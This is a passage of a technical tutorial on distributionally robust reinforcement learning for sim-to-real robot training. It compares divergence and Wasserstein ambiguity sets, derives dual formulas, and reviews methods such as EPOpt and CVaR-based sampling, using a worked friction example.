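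With limited data, the fitted covariance can shrink toward zero while the mean is still wrong, as in the single-reading example. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards a wider distribution. They tested it on a simulated arm with four unknown body masses. The bonus reduced the distance between the fitted and true masses from 6.19 kg to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded runs, and from 3.35 kg to 2.28 kg with 40. The experiment did not test whether policies trained on the wider distributions achieve higher reward.

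### A population of robots or a belief about one

If p0 describes a fleet, the true distribution is the actual share of robots with each ξ, and a ball around p0 can contain it. Data for such a p0 must come from many robots, because a fit to one robot's recordings converges on that robot's ξ. Pooling all the robots' transitions in the likelihood above isn't ideal either, because that formula averages over ξ separately for each transition and so ignores that thousands of them came from the same robot.

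If p0 describes a belief about one robot, the truth is a single point ξ*. A continuous p0 gives every single point probability zero, so the KL divergence of the truth from p0 is infinite, and no KL ball around p0 contains the truth, however large its radius. The Wasserstein distance is finite. All the probability has to move to ξ*, so the distance is the average distance from a draw of p0 to ξ*. In the experiment with 20 runs, the fit without the entropy bonus gave the heaviest body a mean of 173.2 kg and a standard deviation of 8.2 kg, while its true mass was 167.1 kg. The Wasserstein distance from that fit to the truth is 8.3 kg. If the mean had been correct, the distance would still have been 6.6 kg because of the spread.

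A KL ball can also give a nearly correct guarantee if it contains a distribution concentrated near ξ*. Let R be a region around ξ*, and let q be p0 restricted to R and renormalized. The KL divergence of q from p0 is log(1/p0(R)). If the policy's return hardly varies within R, the average return under q is close to the return on the real robot, so a ball that contains q gives nearly the right guarantee. However, this requires a large radius. If p0 is uniform over the ranges of six parameters and R covers a tenth of each range, the divergence is log(10⁶), or about 13.8. A ball of radius ρ = 0.1 contains q only if R already holds at least 90.5 percent of the probability under p0. A small KL ball therefore protects against small errors in the probabilities but guarantees little about performance on the particular real robot.

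A related problem arises when a designer measures 30 robots and uses the 30 values as p0. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around this p0 contains it with probability zero.

### Divergences and the direction of KL

For finitely many parameter values, the common divergences are:

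| Name | Formula, summed over ξ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, D(q‖p0) | q log(q / p0) |
| Reverse KL divergence, D(p0‖q) | p0 log(p0 / q) |
| Chi-square divergence | (q − p0)² / p0 |
| Total variation | ½ \|q − p0\| |

For continuous parameters, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. All four belong to the family of φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio q/p0 under p0. They compare the two distributions value by value and ignore how far apart the values are. Moving probability from friction 0.5 to 0.49 therefore changes the divergence as much as moving it to an equally probable value at the other end of the range.

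The KL and chi-square divergences are infinite whenever q gives probability to a value that p0 excludes, so inside these balls the adversary can only reweight values that p0 includes. If p0 covers friction from 0.2 to 0.8, the adversary can't choose 0.1, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that such balls leave out too many relevant distributions. But the restriction is useful when p0 excludes values because they are physically impossible.

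KL and chi-square differ most on rare values. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.044 and a chi-square divergence of 0.11. Raising one from 0.001 to 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.37, about 8 times as large, but a chi-square divergence of 9.8, about 88 times as large. A chi-square ball is therefore restrictive for a designer who worries about having badly underestimated a rare condition.

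The reach of a KL ball also depends on the spread of p0, so a ball of fixed radius protects least when the fit is most overconfident. If p0 is normal with standard deviation σ, shifting its mean by m gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²), so a radius of 0.1 permits a shift of about 0.45σ. Shifting the fitted distribution for the heaviest body onto the correct mean would require a radius of 0.28. If the fit had a tenth of that spread around the same wrong mean, the required radius would be 28.

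Reversing the direction of KL changes the adversary's options completely. D(p0‖q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to a value that has some under p0, so the adversary can't drop any value. However, it can add new ones. Suppose it moves a fraction ε of all the probability to a value x that p0 excludes, scaling everything else down by 1 − ε. Then p0/q equals 1/(1 − ε) at every value in p0, so

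D(p0‖q) = −log(1 − ε).

Setting this equal to ρ gives ε = 1 − exp(−ρ), which is about 9.5 percent at ρ = 0.1 and 63 percent at ρ = 1. The value x can be anything the simulator accepts, however remote. Suppose that at a friction of 0.01 the cautious policy B falls off a ledge and earns −1,000. Moving 9.5 percent of the probability to that friction lowers the policy's average from 73.5 under p0 to about −29. With this divergence, the designer therefore has to state which values are allowed.

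Total variation lets the adversary both remove all probability from some values and place up to ρ on any allowed value, whether or not p0 includes it. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature restricts all these balls to values with positive probability under p0. This explains why *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) describes φ-divergence balls in general as unable to cover events missing from the reference data. That is true of the restricted form, but not of unrestricted total variation or reverse KL balls.

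### Wasserstein distance and the scale of each parameter

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the parameter values are. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each value ξ to each value ξ′ to turn p0 into q. For each plan, multiply the probability moved by the distance d(ξ, ξ′) and sum over all moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such sum over all plans. q can therefore put probability on a new value if it is near an old one. In the friction example, moving the 0.1 probability at friction 0.2 to friction 0.1 adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the sum.

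The designer has to choose d, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* treats as a way to build in knowledge of the task. The paper also lists a badly specified cost among the choices that can make a method fail. With one parameter the choice is mostly a matter of units, but with several it determines which errors the policy is trained to handle. Suppose d adds up the changes in friction, in mass measured in kilograms and in delay measured in seconds. Lowering friction from 0.5 to 0.2 then counts as much as adding 0.3 kg to a robot or 0.3 seconds to its reaction time. The extra mass may be barely noticeable, while the delay would make many robots fall over. If the designer records delay in milliseconds instead, the same delay counts a thousand times more, and the adversary will hardly change it. The divergences don't have this problem, since changing units leaves the ratio q/p0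 unchanged.

The mismatch can be extreme. Kamaras and Ramamoorthy simulate rope-like objects with stiffness from 1,000 to 50,000 pascals and length from 195 to 305 millimetres. In these units, the full range of length spans the same distance as 0.2 percent of the range of stiffness, so a Wasserstein ball would allow meaningful variation almost only in length.

The choice of units can reverse a conclusion about p0. When the four masses were fitted without the entropy bonus, their combined error fell from 6.19 kg with 20 recorded runs to 3.35 kg with 40. Nearly all of that error came from the heaviest body. If each error is converted to a percentage of the true mass before they are combined, the result rises from 7.1 percent with 20 runs to 8.4 percent with 40, so the larger dataset produced a worse fit by this measure.

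A common remedy is to divide each parameter by a scale before computing distances:

d(ξ, ξ′) = |friction − friction′| / s₁ + |mass − mass′| / s₂ + |delay − delay′| / s₃.

The scales s₁, s₂ and s₃ should be changes that the designer considers equally plausible, such as the typical measurement error of each parameter. The standard deviations of p0 are convenient scales, but they share a weakness with the KL ball. If a fit has collapsed, they shrink too, and the ball becomes tiny in physical units. The scales can instead be changes that reduce the return by equal amounts, though these depend on the policy. For a quantity like stiffness, where doubling matters more than adding a fixed amount, the distance should use logarithms. The distance can also come from a learned representation of the parameters.

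Scaling each parameter separately still ignores any correlation between them. If two parameters usually rise together, the Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by using the inverse of their covariance matrix. With a correlation of 0.9, raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.03. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives 4.47, so this unusual combination is penalized more heavily but not ruled out.

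Physically impossible parameter combinations should be excluded entirely. A uniform rod's mass and length determine its moment of inertia, so an adversary that changes all three independently creates rods that cannot exist. The designer can avoid this by varying only mass and length and computing the inertia from them. Alternatively, the designer can require q to place all its probability on a set of allowed values, as Chen and colleagues do in their definition of the Wasserstein ball. They note that the objective becomes minimax once the radius reaches the largest distance between two allowed values, so the choice of allowed set matters more as the radius grows. With a KL or chi-square ball, the designer doesn't need to specify an allowed set separately if p0 already gives impossible combinations zero probability.

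### The same radius under five distances

A radius is meaningful only for a particular distance. In the friction example, C is best when the probability of low friction is between 0.2 and 3/7, A is best below that range, and B is best above it. The next table gives the highest probability of low friction within each ball at ρ = 0.1, with q restricted to the three friction values. The Wasserstein distance here is based on the absolute difference in friction, so the shortest move to low friction is from 0.5 to 0.2, which adds 0.3 to the distance per unit of probability moved.

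| Distance | Highest probability of friction 0.2 at ρ = 0.1 | Policy selected | Radii that select C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.195 | A | 0.111 to 1.20 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | A and C tie | 0.100 to 0.329 |
| KL | 0.257 | C | 0.044 to 0.364 |
| Reverse KL | 0.282 | C | 0.037 to 0.263 |
| Wasserstein | 0.433 | B | 0.030 to 0.099 |

The same radius leads to the fastest policy under one distance and the most cautious under another. Measuring friction in hundredths would also change the Wasserstein row. At ρ = 0.1, the probability would rise only to 0.103, and policy A would be selected. Reusing a radius from another project is therefore safe only if the distance, the scaling and the nominal distribution are comparable.

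### Which distance to use

The choice of distance depends mainly on how p0 might be wrong. If its range is right but the weights are doubtful, a divergence is enough. If the range itself may be too narrow or off-centre, as when p0 is fitted to a small dataset, the ball has to include distributions that put weight on values outside that range.

| Distance | Values that p0 excludes | Effect of units | Fits best when |
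|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Never allowed | None | p0 covers every realistic value, but its probabilities are uncertain |
| Chi-square | Never allowed | None | As for KL, but the designer trusts p0 about which values are rare |
| Reverse KL | Up to 1 − exp(−ρ) in total, at any distance | None | p0 consists of observed frequencies, none of which should vanish, and the designer can list the allowed values |
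| Total variation | Up to ρ in total, at any distance | None | A limited share of robots or episodes may be entirely different from p0, within a known set |
| Wasserstein | Allowed, at a cost that grows with distance | Decisive | Estimates may be off by a certain amount, p0 is a small sample or a narrow fit, and the designer can say what counts as near |

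## Training against the worst distribution in a divergence ball

Training has to recompute the worst distribution after every change to the policy, so this step must take little compute. For KL and chi-square balls, it requires only a search over a single number once the simulator has produced the returns.

### Turning the KL ball into a price

Fix a policy and write J for its return at a randomly drawn ξ. The adversary wants the lowest average E_q[J] among all distributions with D(q‖p0) ≤ ρ. Suppose we drop this limit and charge a price instead. The adversary may choose any q, but pays β for each unit of divergence above ρ and receives β for each unit it leaves unused. It then minimizes

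E_q[J] + β (D(q‖p0) − ρ).

For any q inside the ball, the second term is zero or negative, so the minimum of the whole expression over all q is at most the worst average in the ball. Every β > 0 therefore gives a lower bound on that average.

To compute the bound, define a reweighted version of p0:

q_β = p0 exp(−J/β) / Z, where Z = E_p0[exp(−J/β)].

Taking logarithms gives J = −β log(q_β/p0) − β log Z. Substituting this for J, we get

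E_q[J] + β D(q‖p0) = β D(q‖q_β) − β log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is q_β. The lower bound is then −β log Z − βρ.

The last step is to choose β. When β is very large, q_β is almost the same as p0. As β falls, q_β shifts toward the lowest returns and its divergence from p0 rises continuously. At the β where the divergence equals ρ, the charge is zero and the bound equals the average return under q_β. But q_β lies in the ball, so its average cannot be below the worst one. The two must therefore be equal, and we have

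worst average = sup over β > 0 of { −β log E_p0[exp(−J/β)] − βρ }.

If the ball is so large that no β brings the divergence up to ρ, the supremum is the lowest return, which is the limit as β goes to zero.

Kuhn et al. and *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derive the same formula for losses. They introduce a second dual variable for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, then eliminate it. The formula requires E_p0[exp(−J/β)] to be finite, which bounded returns guarantee.

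The dual variable β is measured in units of return. It is the rate at which the worst average falls as ρ grows, so raising ρ by 0.01 lowers the worst average by about 0.01β.

### The friction example under KL

Policy A earns 0 on the slick floor and 100 on the other two. With ρ = 0.1, a Lagrange multiplier of 50 gives a lower bound of 70.3 on the policy's worst-case average, and a multiplier of 200 gives 67.4. The highest lower bound is 74.3, at a multiplier of 88.1. At that multiplier, the slick floor's weight relative to the other floors rises by a factor of exp(100/88.1), or about 3.1, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.257.

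The optimal Lagrange multiplier is 44.1 for C and 13.2 for B. The multipliers are proportional to the gaps between each policy's returns on the slick floor and elsewhere (100, 50 and 15 points), so all three policies face the same worst distribution. The next table shows how the policies compare as the ball grows.

| Radius ρ | Probability of friction 0.2 | Worst average of A | Worst average of C | Worst average of B |
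|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | **90** | 85 | 73.5 |
| 0.044 | 0.200 | **80** | **80** | 72 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 74.3 | **77.2** | 71.1 |
| 0.364 | 0.429 | 57.1 | **68.6** | **68.6** |
| 1 | 0.689 | 31.1 | 55.5 | **64.7** |
| 2.303 | 1 | 0 | 40 | **60** |

As ρ increases, the selected policy changes from A to C at ρ = 0.044 and from C to B at ρ = 0.364. At ρ = log 10 ≈ 2.303, the ball first contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the slick floor. The robust objective then equals the minimax objective, and enlarging the ball further changes nothing. B is the minimax policy, so the robust objective selects it from about a sixth of that radius.

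### Exponential risk

The dual formula contains the term −β log E[exp(−J/β)], which was known long before its use in robot training as the exponential, or entropic, risk-adjusted value of a random return J. This average gives low returns more weight, and for large β it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Kuhn and colleagues point out a parallel in risk-sensitive control, where an imaginary adversary may change the noise distribution in any way but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence.

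A designer could fix β instead of searching for it, but the ball would then have a different radius for each policy. With β fixed at 44.1, the probability of the slick floor is 0.52 for A, 0.26 for C and 0.14 for B, so the most fragile policy faces the harshest distribution. The result would also depend on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward makes the weights more extreme if β is fixed, but if ρ is fixed, the best β also doubles and the weights stay the same.

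With ρ fixed, the worst average over the KL ball is the negative of a known risk measure, entropic value-at-risk. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) credits the definition to Ahmadi-Javid. For a loss L and a level α between 0 and 1, the measure is the smallest value of η log(E[exp(L/η)]/α) over η > 0. The correspondence holds when L = −J and α = exp(−ρ), so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to α ≈ 0.905.

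### The chi-square ball

For the chi-square divergence, E_p0[(q/p0 − 1)²], there is a formula without any search. The change in the average return is

E_q[J] − E_p0[J] = E_p0[(q/p0 − 1)(J − mean)],

where the mean is the average under p0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product can't be lower than minus the square root of the divergence times the variance of J. The lowest possible average is therefore

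mean − √(ρ × variance),

and the weights that attain it are q/p0 = 1 − √ρ (J − mean)/SD, where SD is the standard deviation of J.

Under p0, A has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, C has 85 and 15, and B has 73.5 and 4.5. At ρ = 0.1 their worst averages are 80.5, 80.3 and 72.1, so A is narrowly the best. A and C are equal when 90 − 30√ρ = 85 − 15√ρ, which gives ρ = 1/9.

The formula is exact only while all the weights are non-negative, which requires √ρ times the gap between the highest return and the mean to be at most one standard deviation. Suppose a policy earns 100 on a tenth of the floors and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so at ρ = 1 the formula gives −20, although the policy never earns less than 0. This happens because the weight on the good floors has become negative. When a weight is negative, the formula's value can fall as a return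 rises, because a high return adds to the variance, whereas the true worst average never falls when a return rises.

A version that holds at every radius keeps only the values whose return is below a threshold η:

worst average = sup over η of { η − √(1 + ρ) × √(E_p0[max(η − J, 0)²]) }.

The worst-case weights are then proportional to max(η − J, 0), so they are zero for every value of ξ where the policy's return exceeds η. With a KL ball, the weights shrink at high returns but never reach zero.

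Kuhn and colleagues, crediting Hu and Hong, show that if the loss is linear in ξ and p0 is normal, the worst distribution in a KL ball is the same normal distribution with its mean shifted. For returns, the worst average is then the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations, so a small KL ball acts roughly like a chi-square ball of twice the radius. For policy A at ρ = 0.1, this approximation gives 76.6, while the exact value is 74.3.

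### CVaR as a cap on the probability ratio

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, also fits this scheme. Its ambiguity set contains every q with q/p0 ≤ 1/α at all values of ξ. The adversary raises the lowest returns to the cap, then the next lowest, and stops when it has used up all the probability. What remains is p0 restricted to its worst fraction α. The corresponding dual is

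CVaR = sup over y of { y − E_p0[max(y − J, 0)]/α },

where the best y is the return that separates the worst fraction from the rest.

In the friction example, the probability of the slick floor becomes 0.1/α, capped at 1. A is best for α above 0.5, C for α between 0.233 and 0.5, and B for α below 0.233. At α = 0.1, a common choice in robot training, the objective is already minimax, because the slick floor makes up the entire worst tenth.

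Any q that satisfies the cap has log(q/p0) ≤ log(1/α) everywhere, so its KL divergence from p0 is at most log(1/α). The KL ball of that radius therefore contains the whole CVaR set and is at least as pessimistic. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* states the same ordering for losses. The KL ball can be much more pessimistic. With α = 0.5, CVaR raises the probability of the slick floor to 0.2, while the KL ball of radius log 2 raises it to 0.58.

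Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst expected loss over a total variation ball of radius ρ is ρ times the highest possible loss plus 1 − ρ times the CVaR, here the average over the worst fraction 1 − ρ of losses. For policy A at ρ = 0.1, the lowest return is 0 and the average over the worst 90% of returns is 88.9, so the worst expected return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 88.9 = 80. Bäuerle and Glauner find a similar link for problems with an independent disturbance at every step, where the robust problem for certain ambiguity sets coincides with minimizing a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR.

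### The training loop

The KL dual leads to a short algorithm:

```
choose an initial policy π, a radius ρ, and numbers n and m
repeat
    draw ξ_1, ..., ξ_n from p0
    for each i
        run m episodes with policy π and parameters ξ_i
        J_i = average return of those episodes
    find the β > 0 that maximizes
        -β log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(-J_i/β) ) - βρ
    w_i = exp(-J_i/β) / Σ_j exp(-J_j/β)
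    change π a little to increase Σ_i w_i J_i, with the w_i held fixed
until the worst average stops improving
```

A program can find β by bisection, stopping when Σ w_i log(n w_i), the divergence of the weights from equal weights, equals ρ. It should subtract the lowest return from every J_i before taking exponentials, which leaves the weights unchanged and avoids dividing zero by zero.

The last step can hold the weights fixed even though a different policy has a different worst distribution. The weights already minimize the average over the ball, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on that average. The gradient of the worst average is therefore the gradient of the average under the current worst distribution. This holds only for small policy updates. After a large one, the old weights may still emphasize a failure that the new policy no longer has.

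For a chi-square ball, the program would use weights proportional to max(η − J_i, 0). For CVaR, it would give equal weights to the αn lowest returns and zero to the others. The policy update can use any standard policy gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. Each episode's contribution to the update is multiplied by its weight.

### What goes wrong in small and noisy batches

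The loop estimates the worst average from a batch of n draws from p0. This estimate is too high on average because −log is convex, so the expected −log of a batch average is above −log of the true average. Choosing the best β separately for each batch raises the estimate further.

Suppose a batch contains ten floors and ρ = 0.1. The probability that none of them is slick is 0.35. In that case, policy A earns 100 on every floor, all the weights are equal, and the update contains no information about slick floors. Averaged over all possible batches, the estimate for A is 78.6, while the true worst average is 74.3. The estimate is too high by 4.3 points for A, 2.2 for C and 0.6 for B, so small batches favour A, the fragile policy. They also change the effective radius. Training that maximizes the average of these batch estimates would switch from A to C at a radius of about 0.08 instead of 0.044.

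*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) bounds this overstatement for CVaR and chi-square balls. If returns vary over a range of width B, the bound is on the order of B/√(αn) for CVaR and B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) for a chi-square ball. With α = 0.1 and 240 draws, 1/√(αn) is about 0.2, so the CVaR bound doesn't exclude an error of a fifth of the range. When the returns are spread smoothly, the error shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n, whatever the size of the ambiguity set. This faster rate doesn't cover the friction example, where returns jump from 0 to 100.

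Noise in the returns causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 80 at every value of ξ, but single episodes vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 20. With one episode per parameter value, the loop gives high weights to the values whose episodes happened to go badly, and it trains the policy more on floors that are no harder than the rest. If the noise is normal, the computed worst average at ρ = 0.1 is 80 − 20√0.2, or about 71, instead of 80. With 16 episodes per value, the standard deviation of each J_i falls to 5 and the computed worst average rises to 77.8.

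Averaging over more episodes leaves fewer distinct values of ξ for the same simulation time, which makes the small-batch error worse. The two errors won't reliably cancel, because one depends mainly on how rare the hard parameters are and the other on how random each episode is. A remedy that needs less simulation is to use the same random numbers, such as the same starting positions and sensor noise, at every value of ξ. Muratore and colleagues trace this technique, called common random numbers, to the 1950s. Luck that shifts all the returns equally then has no effect on the weights, because they depend only on differences between returns.

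Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted batch. A standard estimate is (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i². As a share of the batch, this is about 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of q from p0. In the friction example, the share is 79 percent at ρ = 0.1, 45 percent at q_low = 3/7, where B takes over from C, and 10 percent when all the weight is on the slick floor. With normally distributed returns, the share is exp(−2ρ), so a batch of 240 at ρ = 2 is equivalent to about four equally weighted draws. For CVaR, the share is α.

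Importance sampling can recover much of this loss. The program draws hard parameters more often than p0 does and multiplies each weight by p0 divided by the probability it used. If it drew the slick floor with probability 3/7, for example, all the draws would have equal weight at ρ = 0.364. Choosing a good sampling scheme requires knowing in advance where the policy fails. With six parameters and a changing policy, a scheme that suited an earlier policy could miss the parameters where the current one fails.

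### Selecting the hardest parameters: EPOpt and its successor

Most robot-learning work in this line has used CVaR or another rule for selecting difficult environments, rather than KL weights. The standard early example is *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016). In each iteration, *EPOpt* samples 240 sets of parameters, runs one episode with each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of episodes, where ε plays the role of α.

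They tested it on a simulated one-legged hopper with four uncertain parameters: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. After training, they measured returns over a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with mean parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
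| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst tenth of episodes lowered the mean return by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Varying the parameters at all had a larger effect on the mean, nearly doubling it. However, training on the worst half gave lower 5th and 10th percentiles than training on all episodes. The comparison does not include the spread over repeated training runs, so this result may be due to chance.

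In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Robustness to errors in some parameters can therefore carry over to errors in another, at least in this simulator, but a divergence ball over the three varied parameters doesn't guarantee this.

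The method had practical difficulties that any weighting scheme may share. With small ε, learning was unstable if the selection began immediately, because policy gradient methods need some good episodes to learn from and the selection discards them. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 iterations and on the worst fraction for the next 100. They also found that the update needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected return that the program subtracts from each episode's return. A baseline only reduces noise in ordinary training, but they cite a proof by Tamar and colleagues that omitting it biases the gradient for CVaR. In their own test, performance dropped very quickly without one.

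Their stated objective ranks parameter values by expected return, but the program ranks single episodes, so an episode can rank low because of bad luck rather than hard parameters, as described above. The effect was probably small for the final hopper policy. At each parameter setting, the 10th percentile of its returns was nearly the same as the mean, so chance within an episode hardly mattered. Chance may have mattered more earlier in training.

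In *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) objected that training only on the worst episodes sacrifices average performance. They proved that the return in the worst environment is at least the average return over the sampled environments, minus penalties for how much their dynamics differ from those of the worst one and for the size of the policy update. Sampling environments that have high returns or resemble the worst one can raise this lower bound.

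In practice, their program draws 100 parameter settings uniformly and runs one episode with each. It then computes a score for each setting:

score = return − κ × (distance to the worst setting's parameters).

The method trains on the settings that score at least as high as the worst one, or in the experiments at least as high as all of the worst tenth. It therefore drops settings that have mediocre returns and are far from the worst one, and keeps those that have very good returns or are close to the worst one. It chooses the sampling distribution to raise a bound, not to lower the policy's average return, so it isn't distributionally robust training in the sense used here. The proof that the worst-case return never falls also assumes that the return in the worst setting changes little between iterations.

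Jiang and colleagues compared the method with domain randomization and with their own implementation of EPOpt at α = 0.1. The figures below are means over four training runs. "Worst" is the average over the worst tenth of the sampled environments.

| Task | Jiang and colleagues: average / worst | Domain randomization: average / worst | EPOpt: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,065 / 1,878 | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 |
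| Hopper | 2,257 / 2,048 | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,537 / 2,167 | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 |
| Inverted pendulum | 929 / 351 | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 |
| Double pendulum | 9,185 / 5,137 | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 |
| Cartpole | 999 / 988 | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 |

On the walker, the half-cheetah and the cartpole, training on the worst tenth gave a lower return on the worst tenth than training for the average did. The optimization failed, since a policy that maximized the worst-case objective would by definition have the highest return on the worst tenth. The reason may be that only ten episodes per iteration remained for the update. Adding good episodes back helped on all three tasks, even though they aren't part of the objective. A designer who sees a robustly trained policy fail in hard conditions should therefore check whether training worked before changing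 the radius.

### Predicting which parameters are hard

Selection requires running many episodes that are not used for training. To train on 24 parameter values from the worst tenth, the program must try 240 and discard 216. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces these trials with predictions from a small neural network, trained on the parameter values and returns from earlier iterations. For each new candidate, the network predicts a mean loss and a standard deviation, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The program runs episodes only with the candidates that have the highest combined mean and standard deviation. It keeps exploring parameter values that it has rarely tried because their predictions are uncertain.

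The method depends on difficult parameters staying difficult from one iteration to the next. Wang and colleagues prove that a small policy update is likely to preserve the difficulty ranking, and they acknowledge that prediction errors bias the gradient. In tests that included robot control with randomized physics, they report better robustness in the tail than competing methods and more efficient learning than CVaR selection. Because the network combines evidence from neighbouring parameter values, it may reduce some of the noise from single episodes.

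However, the number of candidates determines the objective. Choosing the worst 24 out of 240 approximates CVaR at α = 0.1, and choosing the worst 24 out of 2,400 approximates it at α = 0.01. Since predictions take almost no compute, a designer may enlarge the pool to search more thoroughly and unintentionally end up close to minimax training.

Few methods place a KL or chi-square ball on the distribution of simulator parameters and train a robot's policy against the worst member, apart from schemes that learn an adversarial distribution and train it at several radii. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes distributionally robust work in sim-to-real RL as protection against bounded shifts in the transitions. It mentions Active Domain Randomization, which concentrates training on the most difficult variations, as an extension of domain randomization. The evidence for KL weights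 over parameters is therefore mostly indirect. The CVaR experiments support giving hard parameters more weight, but they give little evidence about whether smooth exponential weights would have avoided the instability that came with discarding nine episodes in ten.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) derives the same dual for training language models, with a KL ball over spans of the model's responses. Closer to robotics, *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) applies a variant of it to planning, where a program evaluates a plan in a finite number of cases. Its ball limits a weighted sum of the KL divergence and the cost of moving probability between cases. The resulting dual has the same log-average of exponentials, but with a transport cost subtracted from each loss. The transport cost penalizes moving probability far, while the KL term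 penalizes multiplying the probability of a rare extreme case many times over, even if that case lies close to a common one.

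## Training against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move probability to parameter values that p0 excludes, so reweighting a batch of draws from p0 is no longer enough. The training algorithm has to search for harder parameters near the ones it has drawn, and how well training works depends largely on that search.

### From a worst distribution to nearby harder parameters

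Fix a policy and write J(ξ) for its return. The adversary wants the transport plan from nominal values ξ to new values ξ′ that has the lowest average return E[J(ξ′)], but the average distance E[d(ξ, ξ′)] may not exceed ρ. As with the KL ball, we can replace the limit with a price, here λ per unit of average distance. The adversary then minimizes

E[J(ξ′) + λ d(ξ, ξ′)] − λρ.

As before, the minimum is a lower bound on the worst average in the ball.

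Without the limit, nothing links the moves from one nominal value to the moves from another. Each ξ can simply go to the ξ′ with the lowest sum of return and moving charge. The search over distributions becomes a separate search from each nominal value for a nearby, harder one:

J_λ(ξ) = min over ξ′ of { J(ξ′) + λ d(ξ, ξ′) }.

The highest of the resulting lower bounds is exact:

worst average = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_p0[J_λ(ξ)] − λρ }.

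The reason is the same as for the KL ball. At the λ where the average distance reaches ρ, the bound equals the average return under a distribution inside the ball. If two destinations tie at that λ, the adversary can split the probability between them to make the average distance exactly ρ. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives the same formula for losses, with a maximum in place of the minimum. The formula holds whenever the loss and the distance function are continuous.

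Like β, the dual variable λ is the rate at which the worst average falls as the radius grows.

### The friction example under the Wasserstein distance

In this example, the adversary can move probability only among the three friction values, and the distance between two values is their difference. Moving probability from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers policy A's return by 100 and incurs a penalty of 0.3λ, so it is worthwhile if λ is below 333. Moving it from 0.8 to 0.2 doubles the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 167.

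At ρ = 0.1, a dual multiplier of 200 gives a lower bound of 46 on A's worst average, and a multiplier of 500 gives 40. The highest bound is 56.7, at a multiplier of 333.3. At that multiplier, the adversary does equally well by moving probability from 0.5 or leaving it there. It moves 0.1/0.3, or a third of the total probability, which raises the probability of the slick floor from 0.1 to 0.433.

| Radius ρ | Probability of friction 0.2 | Worst average of A | Worst average of C | Worst average of B |
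|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | **90** | 85 | 73.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.200 | **80** | **80** | 72 |
| 0.0986 | 0.429 | 57.1 | **68.6** | **68.6** |
| 0.18 | 0.700 | 30 | 55 | **64.5** |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 40 | **60** |

The selected policy changes from A to C at ρ = 0.03 and from C to B at ρ = 0.0986. The adversary first moves probability from friction 0.5 to 0.2, because 0.5 is closer to 0.2 than 0.8 is, and has moved all of it by ρ = 0.18. Moving the remaining 0.3 of probability from 0.8, a distance of 0.6, takes another 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The objective therefore becomes minimax at ρ = 0.36, and increasing the radius further changes nothing. With a KL ball, the adversary would instead take probability from both rougher floors in proportion.

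Limiting the adversary to three friction values protects A. If the simulator also accepts a friction of 0.49, and A already slides away there and earns 0, then moving all the probability from 0.5 to 0.49 needs a radius of only 0.006 and lowers A's average from 90 to 30. An adversary restricted to a KL ball around the same p0 could never find this failure. A designer who allows intermediate values should check that such a sudden drop is real, because the adversary will exploit a simulator error just as readily.

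### The Lipschitz bound

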